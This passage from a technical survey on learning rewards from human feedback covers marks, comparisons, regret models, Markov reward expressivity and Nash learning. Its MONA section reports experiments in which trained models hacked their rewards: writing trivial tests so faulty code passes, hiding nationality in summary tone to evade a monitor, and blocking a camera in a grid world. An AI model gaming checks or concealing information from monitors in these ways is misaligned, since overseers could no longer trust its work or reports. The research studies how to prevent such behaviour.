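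The argument for marks of agreement assumes that a policy which always agrees with the trainer collects 1 point per step forever, which is not true of tasks that end. In the five-step example, that policy collects only 4.9 before the task ends, while repeatedly stepping forward and back earns 1 and 0 in turn, or about 50 in total. Positive circuits therefore return, even though the trainer never rewards a wrong step.

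The tests used simulated marks in a grid world, and each simulated trainer used marks with only one meaning. Real trainers may mix meanings or add some encouragement to every mark. Adding the same positive constant to every mark doesn't change which action TAMER picks, but it can lead an algorithm that sums the marks to prolong the task.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a discount factor of 0 for another reason, to stop an AI system from learning to hack its reward over several steps, where an early action makes a later one look better to the overseer than it is. The overseer may not notice such a plan, and so may not penalise it.

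MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, it trains the policy to choose the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't affect the update, so training gives the policy no reason to set up a trick that pays off later. The policy can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps.

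The approval could come from the same progress scores that serve as potentials in shaping. These scores don't cancel over a trajectory in MONA as they do in shaping, so mistakes in them can change what the policy learns. For example, if the overseer cares only about tidiness, a robot trained with MONA won't learn to move a chair to reach the stain behind it.

Approval must measure how useful a step is as well as whether it is correct. Otherwise, a policy that maximises each step's mark separately has no incentive to finish its answer.

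Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. The judgements came from language models, automatic checks and formulas, so the experiments don't test how well people can give this kind of approval.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but trivial tests, which let bad code pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

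In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality flagged almost nothing. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality and were about as accurate as they could be without it.

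The third was a simple grid world in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could earn reward for pushing in both, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

These results show that the incentive disappears in practice as well as in the formula. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, because both language-model settings had only two steps. The approval in those settings was also narrow, so the policy probably performed well partly because of what the language model had already learned about writing tests and summaries.

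MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The policy again learned to hide nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should reflect how good a plan looks to the overseer, not the plan's actual results. In 2025, Liang and colleagues took the opposite approach, showing raters simulated outcomes so that flattering answers would no longer fool them. Raters who know the outcome can correct their misjudgements, but they can also reward a plan they don't understand.

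A policy trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. In 2025 they proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably check. For the systems of the time, they advised developers to monitor for reward hacking instead of using MONA.

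A developer can trade some of the protection for performance by letting the policy plan a few steps ahead. In the box-pushing task, longer planning made the agent more capable but also more likely to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they found a planning distance that gave good performance without hacking.

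MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step, such as writing code that returns the expected test outputs. It can also reward an action that misleads the overseer straight away. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They also acknowledge Ngo's 2020 objection to short-sighted training, that a model may learn to pursue goals of its own. MONA removes the reward for long-term tricks, but a model that already has such goals might still attempt them.

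## Treating every judgement as evidence about one hidden reward

Developers can assume that a person has one reward function in mind, which nobody can observe, and that marks, comparisons and corrections are all noisy signs of it. An algorithm then looks for the reward that best explains all the judgements together and trains the policy on it. A doctor reasons similarly when she looks for an illness that would produce both a temperature of 39 degrees and a pain rating of 6 out of 10. A mark and a comparison don't need a common unit or zero point, because each only has to be likely under the same reward.

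### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general formula for this inference. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, which the person may never see listed. A *grounding function* $\psi$ links each option to the behaviour it stands for. The probability of a choice is

$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}},$$

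where $r$ is the hidden reward and $\beta$ measures the person's reliability (it has nothing to do with the drift penalty, which uses the same letter). If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their expected reward. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, they almost always choose the best option. With two options and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues show that the exponential form adds the fewest extra assumptions about a person who falls short of the best option by a fixed amount on average.

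To use a new kind of feedback, a developer has to say what the options were and what each one stands for:

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | Itself |
| Improved version | The original and the improvement | Itself |
| Mark | +1 or −1 | +1: what the system did; −1: what the person expected |
| Picking the best part | All segments of a given length | Itself |
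| Switching a robot off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping there; carrying on |

The set of options the rater chose from affects what the algorithm learns. Suppose a rater changes "200" to "210" in answer A. If the only options were the old and new versions, the edit shows that the new version is better. If the rater could have rewritten anything, the edit also suggests that the other sentences needed no change.

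### Multiplying the evidence

If the judgements are independent of each other once the reward is known, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(r\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\;\propto\;P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\beta_i r(\psi_i(c_i))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}_i}e^{\beta_i r(\psi_i(c'))}}.$$

Here $P(r)$ is how plausible the reward was beforehand, and each judgement has its own reliability $\beta_i$.

This example uses the earlier answers about three and a half hours and assumes that only three rewards are possible. The first gives +1 for each true sentence and −1 for each false one. The second scores only the conclusion, at +1 or −1. The third matches the first, except that the conclusion counts +3 or −3. Every $\beta$ is 1, and the rater expected each sentence to be worth 0. The table gives the probability of each judgement under each reward.

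| Judgement | All sentences equal | Only the conclusion | Conclusion counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 on both of A's true sentences | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| −1 on A's false conclusion | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| B preferred to A | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| "200" corrected to "210" | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

If the three rewards were equally plausible at the start, the third now has a probability of 61%, because the sentence marks make the second less likely and the comparison makes the first less likely. Adding up the marks left A and B tied, whereas the inference favours a reward that fits both the marks and the preference for B.

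Reliability determines how much each scale counts. If the developer decides that sentence marks are worthless and sets their $\beta$ to 0, the probability of "only the conclusion" rises from 17% to 35%. The value of $\beta$ hardly matters when there is only one kind of feedback, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every reward. With several kinds, the ratios between their reliabilities matter, and someone has to choose or estimate them.

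These reliabilities differ from the fixed weights in Fine-Grained RLHF. Fitting the reward to a comparison changes the difference between the two scores in proportion to $\beta(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the person's choice under the current reward. When $p$ is close to 1, the judgement has almost no further effect, however high its $\beta$.

The independence assumption is less reliable when the scales differ. A rater may give twenty sentence marks and one overall verdict. If the rater misread the question, all twenty marks may be wrong for the same reason, yet the formula counts them as twenty separate pieces of evidence and the verdict as only one. A developer can compensate by lowering the $\beta$ of the marks, but the right amount depends on how often such shared errors occur.

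Jeon and colleagues tested combinations of feedback only in simulation. In one example, a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 candidate rewards and removed those that conflicted with a designer's rough reward, one improved motion and one comparison. All the remaining candidates produced the right motion in all four environments. In grid worlds, demonstrations narrowed the candidates fastest at first, and comparisons became more useful later. In both experiments, they treated each piece of feedback as a strict constraint, so the results don't show how well the method works when the feedback contains mistakes.

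Jeon and colleagues also point out that the kind of feedback a person chooses to give is itself evidence. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected it instead, which suggests that a correction wouldn't have been enough.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues tested more kinds of feedback in ten simulated walking, driving and manipulation tasks. Besides ratings, comparisons and corrections, the simulated humans gave demonstrations, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gave the average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions. They trained the reward model on demonstrations by treating each one as preferable to random behaviour.

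Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback, using 10,000 segments or clusters, and averaged the models' predictions. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body learns to run, a policy trained on the averaged predictions did as well as the best policy trained on a single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average performance of the single-feedback policies, and sometimes did worse.

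Earlier trials on HalfCheetah suggest that one bad source can make the average worse. Every pair of feedback types without corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the worst single type, and combinations that included them did worse. The expert policies that supplied the corrections weren't always optimal.

Metz and colleagues also tried giving less weight to reward models whose predictions were uncertain. This also failed in some cases, perhaps because the uncertainty estimates were inaccurate. Even an accurate estimate would not measure how reliable the judge is, because a model trained on thousands of judgements with the same bias can make wrong predictions with very low uncertainty.

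Averaging finished reward models is also different from joint inference, which multiplies probabilities to find a single reward that explains all the feedback. In joint inference, a comparison can change how the algorithm interprets a rating, but here each model was fitted without the others' data. The failure in Walker2d is therefore evidence against simple averaging, but only weak evidence against joint inference.

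The results also raise doubts about judging a reward model by its accuracy, because a closer match to the true reward did not reliably mean a better policy. In Humanoid, policies came close to expert performance with rewards that matched the true one poorly, while in Ant, a closely matching reward still led to poor performance.

### Ranking the signals instead of weighting them

A developer may know which signal matters most without knowing how much more it matters. For this case, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose HERON in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*. A person ranks the signals by importance, and HERON first compares two trajectories on the most important one. If they differ by more than that signal's standard deviation in the collected data, HERON prefers the better trajectory. Otherwise it moves to the next signal, and it discards the pair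 if no signal separates them. HERON then trains a reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

With feedback at several scales, an objective could rank answers by the overall verdict first and break ties by the lowest sentence mark. B then beats A on the overall verdict, and extra true sentences can't help A. If the rater missed A's error when giving the overall verdict and gave both answers +1, the sentence marks would still break the tie in B's favour. Potential-based shaping can't break that tie.

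HERON needs no reliability parameters, and doubling the scale of a signal doesn't change the result if its margin doubles too. But a narrow win and an overwhelming one produce the same label. The margins can also create contradictions. Suppose three answers have overall ratings of 5, 6 and 7 and local scores of 3, 2 and 1, with a margin of 1.5 for the overall rating and 0.5 for the local score. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on local scores, because their overall ratings differ by less than the margin. But the third beats the first on the overall rating, and no single reward can reproduce that cycle.

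Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON mostly on automatic feedback signals. In a traffic-light simulation with six feedback signals, such as queue length and waiting time, its policies scored higher than policies trained on weighted sums of the signals and policies trained directly on the evaluation reward. On APPS, a set of programming problems, HERON solved 10.19% of problems within 50 attempts, compared with 9.81% for an earlier method with hand-written rewards. With one attempt, the figures were 1.72% and 1.71%. HERON's reward in this test also included a hand-written multiplier for programs that passed their tests, so the ranking alone doesn't account for the gain.

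For the small language model Phi-2, the signals were annotators' ratings of correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, ranked in that order. Four automatic judges preferred HERON's answers to the starting model's in 64.6% of cases on average, compared with 57.1% for the best weighted sum. However, HERON used the training algorithm DPO and the weighted sums used REINFORCE, which could explain some or all of the difference. Bukharin and colleagues recommend HERON only when the signals have a clear order of importance.

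### What people judge when they judge a segment

All of these inferences depend on a model of how people turn a reward into feedback. Jeon and colleagues warn that if this model is wrong, a robot may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. For example, people may mark a step against what they expected, not by its reward. The model may be wrong in a similar way about how people compare segments.

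The usual model, from the first section, assumes that people compare segments by their *partial returns*, the sums of the rewards within them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a segment starts and ends. Suppose one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because only the second contains a penalty, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

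Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part, the regret of a segment $\xi$ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\xi)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_{t}r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would earn from situation $s$. The probability of preferring one segment to another is then $\sigma(\mathrm{regret}(\xi^2)-\mathrm{regret}(\xi^1))$.

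Suppose two segments each start in a situation worth −3 and earn a reward of −2. One ends in a situation worth −1 and the other in one worth −8.

| | Partial return | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | −2 | −1 | $-3-(-2-1)=0$ |
| Second segment | −2 | −8 | $-3-(-2-8)=7$ |

Partial return predicts that people will choose each segment half the time, while regret predicts that they will choose the first segment 99.9% of the time.

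When chance does play a part, regret is the sum of $-A^*(s_t,a_t)$ over the segment's steps, where $A^*$ is the *optimal advantage*, an action's advantage over the best policy's action. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. This definition leaves out luck. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, but partial return would favour the winning purchase. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

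The two models agree if both segments start in the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet those conditions, so the difference matters mainly for judgements of parts. If a right answer is worth +1 and a wrong one −1, the two true sentences in answer A have a regret of 0, because the right answer is still possible after them, and the false conclusion has a regret of 2. An idle sentence has a regret of 0 and gains nothing. B's regret is also 0, so the gap between the answers is 2, which matches their overall verdicts.

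### What comparisons can reveal

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the best policies. The segments that people rank highest have zero regret, and a segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is a best action. Comparisons based on partial return give no such guarantee.

The first concerns people who never make mistakes. Suppose a safe option gives 0 and a gamble has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning 11. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the win were only 9. In both cases, people who judge by partial return rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so you can't tell from their comparisons whether the gamble is worth taking. People who judge by regret would prefer the gamble if the win is 11, even when it loses, and the safe option if the win is 9.

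Comparisons between segments of equal length also can't show whether every step's reward is too high by the same amount. Like encouragement added to every mark, this error can lead the policy to prolong the task. Knox and colleagues found that in grid worlds that ended at a goal, learning with partial return failed badly unless they corrected for it, whether the comparisons came from people or a simulation.

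Comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor. Chatbot developers often treat a whole response as a single step, so they have to choose the discount factor without using the comparisons.

### Evidence from people

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online to compare segments from a delivery game. Each move subtracted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins added 1 point and roadblocks subtracted 1. Reaching the destination added 50 points, and running into a sheep subtracted 50. Because the researchers had set these rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment.

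Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and policies learned with the regret model tended to perform better in the game. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that a third measure, the change in expected return over a segment, also fits people's preferences better than partial return. The evidence favours models that include more than the rewards within a segment, at least in a small game where people can work out a good route. The regret model assumes that judges can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

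Metz and colleagues couldn't test this question with their simulated comparisons, because they generated them from the segments' discounted rewards, as the partial return model assumes. They also tried generating feedback from regret. But in the tasks where a body keeps moving indefinitely, the states at the start and end of a segment usually had similar values, so the two measures were nearly the same.

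Regret is also harder to use because $V^*$ depends on the reward the algorithm is trying to learn. Whenever its estimate of that reward changes, the algorithm has to estimate the best policy again. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that contrastive preference learning avoids this by learning a policy directly from preferences, but that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler.

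### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most RLHF systems assume that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows what such a system learns if people actually judge by regret. The algorithm fits a number to each step so that the sums predict people's choices. Under the regret model, these numbers are the optimal advantages, so the supposed reward model learns $A^*$ instead of $r$.

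If the estimate of $A^*$ is perfect, mistaking it for the reward does no harm. The best action in every situation has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so a policy that maximises the total still chooses the best actions, whatever the discount factor. Using $A^*$ as the reward is the same as potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, $V^*$. This may explain why systems that assume partial return often work well even though the assumption describes people poorly. The extra reinforcement learning is unnecessary, though, because the policy could choose the action with the highest $A^*$ at each step.

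If the estimate is imperfect, the mistake can change the policy. Suppose the model gives the best step forward +0.1 instead of 0, and the step back −0.05. Each loop forward and back then earns 0.05, so a policy that maximizes total reward can gain by repeating it. A policy that takes the highest-scoring action at each step goes forward. Knox and colleagues found that the harm depends on the largest total reward the policy can collect in a loop that returns to a situation it has already visited. If the highest estimate in every situation is exactly 0, no loop can earn a positive total, and both policies choose the same actions.

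Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers often train a reward model on replies within a conversation and then optimise each reply alone. That would be a mistake if the score were a reward, because a reply also affects later turns. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes those effects, and optimising each reply alone is correct. Results from the delivery game don't show that raters judge conversations this way, which would require them to know how well the conversation could have gone after a different reply.

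## When no single reward can fit all the judgements

Inferring one reward from many judgements always produces an answer, because some candidate fits best even if none fits well. Trusting that answer means assuming the person's preferences have a particular structure. Mathematicians have identified this structure, and sensible feedback can lack it.

### What a sum of rewards requires

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a person's preferences between *histories*, which are records of everything a system observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an equal chance of two histories. Four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

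- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks a first option at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two the person prefers.
- Continuity: if one option lies between two others in the ranking, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.

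Preferences meet these conditions if and only if each history $h$ has a number $u(h)$, its *utility*, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher average utility. A developer can then reward each step $t$ with the change in utility, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, where $h\cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by $t$, using the same calculation as for dividing a running score. The reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it.

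A *Markov reward* depends only on the current situation and action. It requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1, and the factor must be the same whichever two histories follow. Bowling and colleagues proved that all five conditions hold if and only if

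$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reaches a similar formula by adding *dynamic consistency* to the first four conditions. This means that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's own preferences. The value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following plan $\Pi$ becomes

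$$V(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\gamma(s,a)\,V(s',\Pi),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, or an average over the possible ones. Reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this form, known as a Bellman equation, to break a long task into steps.

Text easily breaks the fifth condition. Readers prefer "a bee is an insect" to "a bee is a fruit", but after the words "It is false that", they prefer the second. No factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference, so a reward that scores each phrase alone can't fit these judgements. A reward model can fit them if its "situation" is the whole text so far, but it then has to learn how each phrase depends on everything before it, which becomes much harder as texts get longer.

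### Goals that step rewards cannot express

Before Bowling and colleagues found their conditions, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considered three ways to state a goal: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. It showed that each way can state goals that no Markov reward can express. One such goal is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

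The same problem arises if an editor accepts British or American spelling as long as the writer doesn't mix them, and a developer rewards each word separately. The reward for "favourite" must be higher than the reward for "favorite" for "colour, favourite" to beat "colour, favorite", but it must be lower for "color, favorite" to beat "color, favourite". Bowling and colleagues trace such failures to their fifth condition. The developer can fix this by letting the reward depend on which spelling the writer used first.

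Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The rewards could express more sets when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others and didn't also have to be equally good. Abel and colleagues gave polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. They also showed that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

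Limits on behaviour can break independence. Suppose a developer wants the most useful policy whose average safety score isn't negative. A bold policy scores 10 for usefulness and −1 for safety, a moderate one 5 and 0, and a cautious one 0 and 1. The developer prefers the moderate policy to the bold one, because the bold one breaks the limit. Now mix each of these two half and half with the cautious policy. The bold mixture averages 5 for usefulness and 0 for safety, and the moderate mixture averages 2.5 and 0.5. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the developer now prefers the bold mixture, which is more useful.

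A strict ranking of signals violates continuity. If sentence marks only settle ties between overall verdicts, even a tiny chance of a better verdict outweighs any gain in sentence marks, so no probability makes the two equally good. Using several separate rewards makes more goals expressible. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterises it. But an algorithm that has to choose one policy still needs a rule for trading the rewards off against each other.

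Completeness may fail too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that treating all goals as reward maximisation rules out goals that people can't compare. A rater torn between a kinder answer and a more accurate one may report a tie, which should mean that the two are equally good. If they were, a small improvement to one would make the rater prefer it, but a rater who can't compare them may remain torn.

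Psychologists have found many ways people's choices violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from their behaviour, so someone with rational goals may still choose badly. The theorem can then still apply to the person's goals, but that is little help to a developer, who has only the person's choices to learn from.

### Judgements that discount the future differently

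Even when every judgement fits a Markov reward of its own, the combination may not. Pitis gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. Play pays 0.5 on the day, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the person cares little about future play. Work pays 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives the value of each plan:

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
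|---|---|---|
| Always play | $0.5/(1-0.5)$ | 1.00 |
| Always work | $0.3/(1-0.9)$ | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | $0.5+0.9\times 3$ | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | $0.75+0.81\times 3$ | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the person replans tomorrow with the same values, playing for one more day looks best again. They end up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

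Pitis proved that this problem is general. He asks for a combined preference with four properties:

- It satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions.
- It is dynamically consistent.
- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combination (*Pareto indifference*).
- It is defined for any set of valid objectives, and every objective makes some difference to it.

No combined preference has all these properties if there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two. The proof uses the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant.

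Suppose two plans starting tomorrow have the same value under objective 1 but differ by $\Delta$ under objective 2. Tomorrow, their combined values differ by $w_2\Delta$, where $w_2$ is the weight on objective 2. If the same action today precedes both plans, the difference in their combined values today can be calculated in two ways. Discounting tomorrow's combined difference by the combined discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$ gives $\gamma_\Sigma w_2\Delta$. Discounting objective 2's difference by its own factor $\gamma_2$ and then weighting it gives $w_2\gamma_2\Delta$. These must be equal, so $\gamma_\Sigma=\gamma_2$. The same argument with the objectives swapped gives $\gamma_\Sigma=\gamma_1$, so no single $\gamma_\Sigma$ works if the objectives discount differently.

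If the objectives share a discount factor, a weighted sum of their rewards works, so the theorem doesn't rule out adding marks for individual sentences to an overall verdict. Problems arise when the discount factors differ. For example, a developer might add marks for how pleasant a tutor's current reply is to ratings of what the student will know next year, with a different discount factor for each.

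### Repairing the objective with memory

In the example, the best plan requires the person to remember having played already. Pitis therefore adds one number $y_i$ per objective to the situation. It starts at 1, multiplies the objective's original weight, and changes at every step:

$$y_i\leftarrow y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}.$$

With $\gamma_\Sigma=0.9$, the factor for work stays at 1 and the factor for play shrinks:

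| Day | Factor for play | Reward for playing | Reward for working | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Play |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.30 | Work |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Work |

The person now plays once and then works, as planned. This takes far less memory than storing the whole history. But the same action earns a different reward on different days, so a developer now needs to know when a step happened to train on its mark.

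The conditions also do not determine $\gamma_\Sigma$. Pitis mentions using the highest of the separate discount factors, or keeping the sum of the weights at 1. But he considers the choice a question of values and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

The largest drawback is that the first day's preferences apply permanently. On day 10, the person would still rather play once and then work, but the plan follows what they wanted on day 1. If the objectives belong to different people, later users have to live with the time preferences of earlier ones. When one objective is a mark meant only for the current step, with a discount factor near 0, the repaired objective gives weight to the first mark and almost none to later ones.

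Pitis suggests two compromises. One resets the factors every $N$ steps, so the person in the example plays once in every $N$ days. The other, *historical discounting*, gradually forgets old preferences:

$$y_i\leftarrow \eta\,y_i\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}+(1-\eta)\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that the current preferences give objective $i$, and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. Pitis tested this on a version of the example in which the person gradually comes to enjoy only occasional play. With $\eta=1$, they played once and worked forever, which was worth 3.200 by the first day's preferences. With $\eta=0.9$, they played once, worked for 14 days and then played every tenth day. The first day's preferences still valued that plan at 3.105, so adapting to the later preferences cost the first day only 3%.

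### Comparisons that go round in circles

A different failure arises when people compare whole answers. Suppose people prefer essay J to essay K by a margin of 2, K to L by 2, and J to L by 1, where a margin is a difference in Bradley-Terry score. A margin of 2 means that 88% of people prefer the first essay. The three preferences agree on the order of the essays, but no scores can reproduce all three margins, because the first two imply that J beats L by 4.

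Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, split such data into a part that scores can explain and a part that they can't. They choose the scores that minimise the squared errors:

$$(s_J-s_K-2)^2+(s_K-s_L-2)^2+(s_J-s_L-1)^2.$$

Setting the average score to 0, the solution is 1 for J, 0 for K and −1 for L.

| Pair | Observed margin | Margin from scores | Left over |
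|---|---|---|---|
| J over K | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| K over L | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| L over J | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The leftover is a cycle in which each essay beats the next by 1. This split is a *Hodge decomposition*. The squares of its two parts sum to the squares of the observed margins ($6+3=9$), so the cycle makes up a third of the total. If people instead preferred L to J by 1, the scores would be 1/3, 0 and −1/3, and the cycle would make up 93%. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the leftover to check the ranking. The scores represent a consensus when it is small, but no overall ranking makes sense when it is large.

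The leftover may just be noise. If each of the three margins in the table has an independent error of about 1, the leftover has an error of about 0.58, so a value of 1 could easily arise by chance. More comparisons would shrink the leftover if it came from noise, but not if the judgements really form a cycle.

A single careful person can produce real cycles. Suppose the three essays rank, from best to worst, J, K, L on accuracy; L, J, K on clarity; and K, L, J on brevity. If the person prefers whichever essay in a pair wins on two of the three criteria, they will choose J over K, K over L, and L over J. A group can produce the same pattern by majority vote even if each member ranks the essays consistently, which is the *Condorcet paradox* of voting theory. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) adds that when annotators disagree with each other, one reward may misrepresent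 them even without a cycle.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward can reproduce the direction of every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also proved that, with at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of possible answers grows. This result assumes that labellers draw their rankings at random from a particular family of distributions. It also counts a single cycle anywhere among the answers, and a reward could still match the majority on nearly every other pair.

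### Competing answers instead of a reward

Some researchers have given up the reward altogether. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model that reads two answers together and predicts the probability $\mathcal P(y\succ y')$ that a random person prefers $y$ to $y'$. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

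This policy is a *Nash equilibrium*. If two players both use it, neither can gain by switching. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a "von Neumann winner".

In the version of the essay example where L beats J, a policy that always writes J loses to L 73% of the time. The equilibrium policy writes J about 38% of the time, K 23% and L 38%, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium mixes answers exactly when no single answer wins a majority against every other. Maximising a reward without a drift penalty tends to settle on one answer whether or not such an answer exists.

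Munos and colleagues argue that mixing answers serves a divided population better. They describe three types of people in nearly equal numbers, whose combined preferences among three answers form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, a Bradley-Terry reward scores one answer slightly above the rest, and the best policy gives only that answer. If that type becomes slightly more common, the policy switches entirely to another answer. The equilibrium policy gives each answer about a third of the time and changes smoothly as the population shifts. A user who asks once still gets one answer at random, though, which suits matters of taste better than questions of safety.

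With a drift penalty, the equilibrium is unique, and Munos and colleagues proved that their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches it. At each step, the current policy competes against a blend of itself and the starting model. In a summarisation experiment with the large language model PaLM 2 as judge, the best Nash-MD version beat ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons, while a version that competed only against itself did so in 48.9%. Munos and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that their approach is better, because the two methods used different learned models.

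Later researchers have tried to make the training more stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible instability in simple self-play and embeds its updates in a scheme that provably converges. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep a reward and add a correction for cycles:

$$s(y_i,y_j)=r(y_i)-r(y_j)+v_i^\top W v_j.$$

Each answer has a score $r$ and a vector $v$. The matrix $W$ satisfies $W^\top=-W$, so swapping two answers reverses the sign of the correction. The score and the correction correspond to the scores and the leftover cycle in a Hodge decomposition. Training starts mainly with the score and gradually adds the correction.

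This leaves open how to use feedback on parts of an answer. Nash-MD gives each answer one number, its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so the algorithm must still determine which sentences were responsible for it.

### When an approximate reward is good enough

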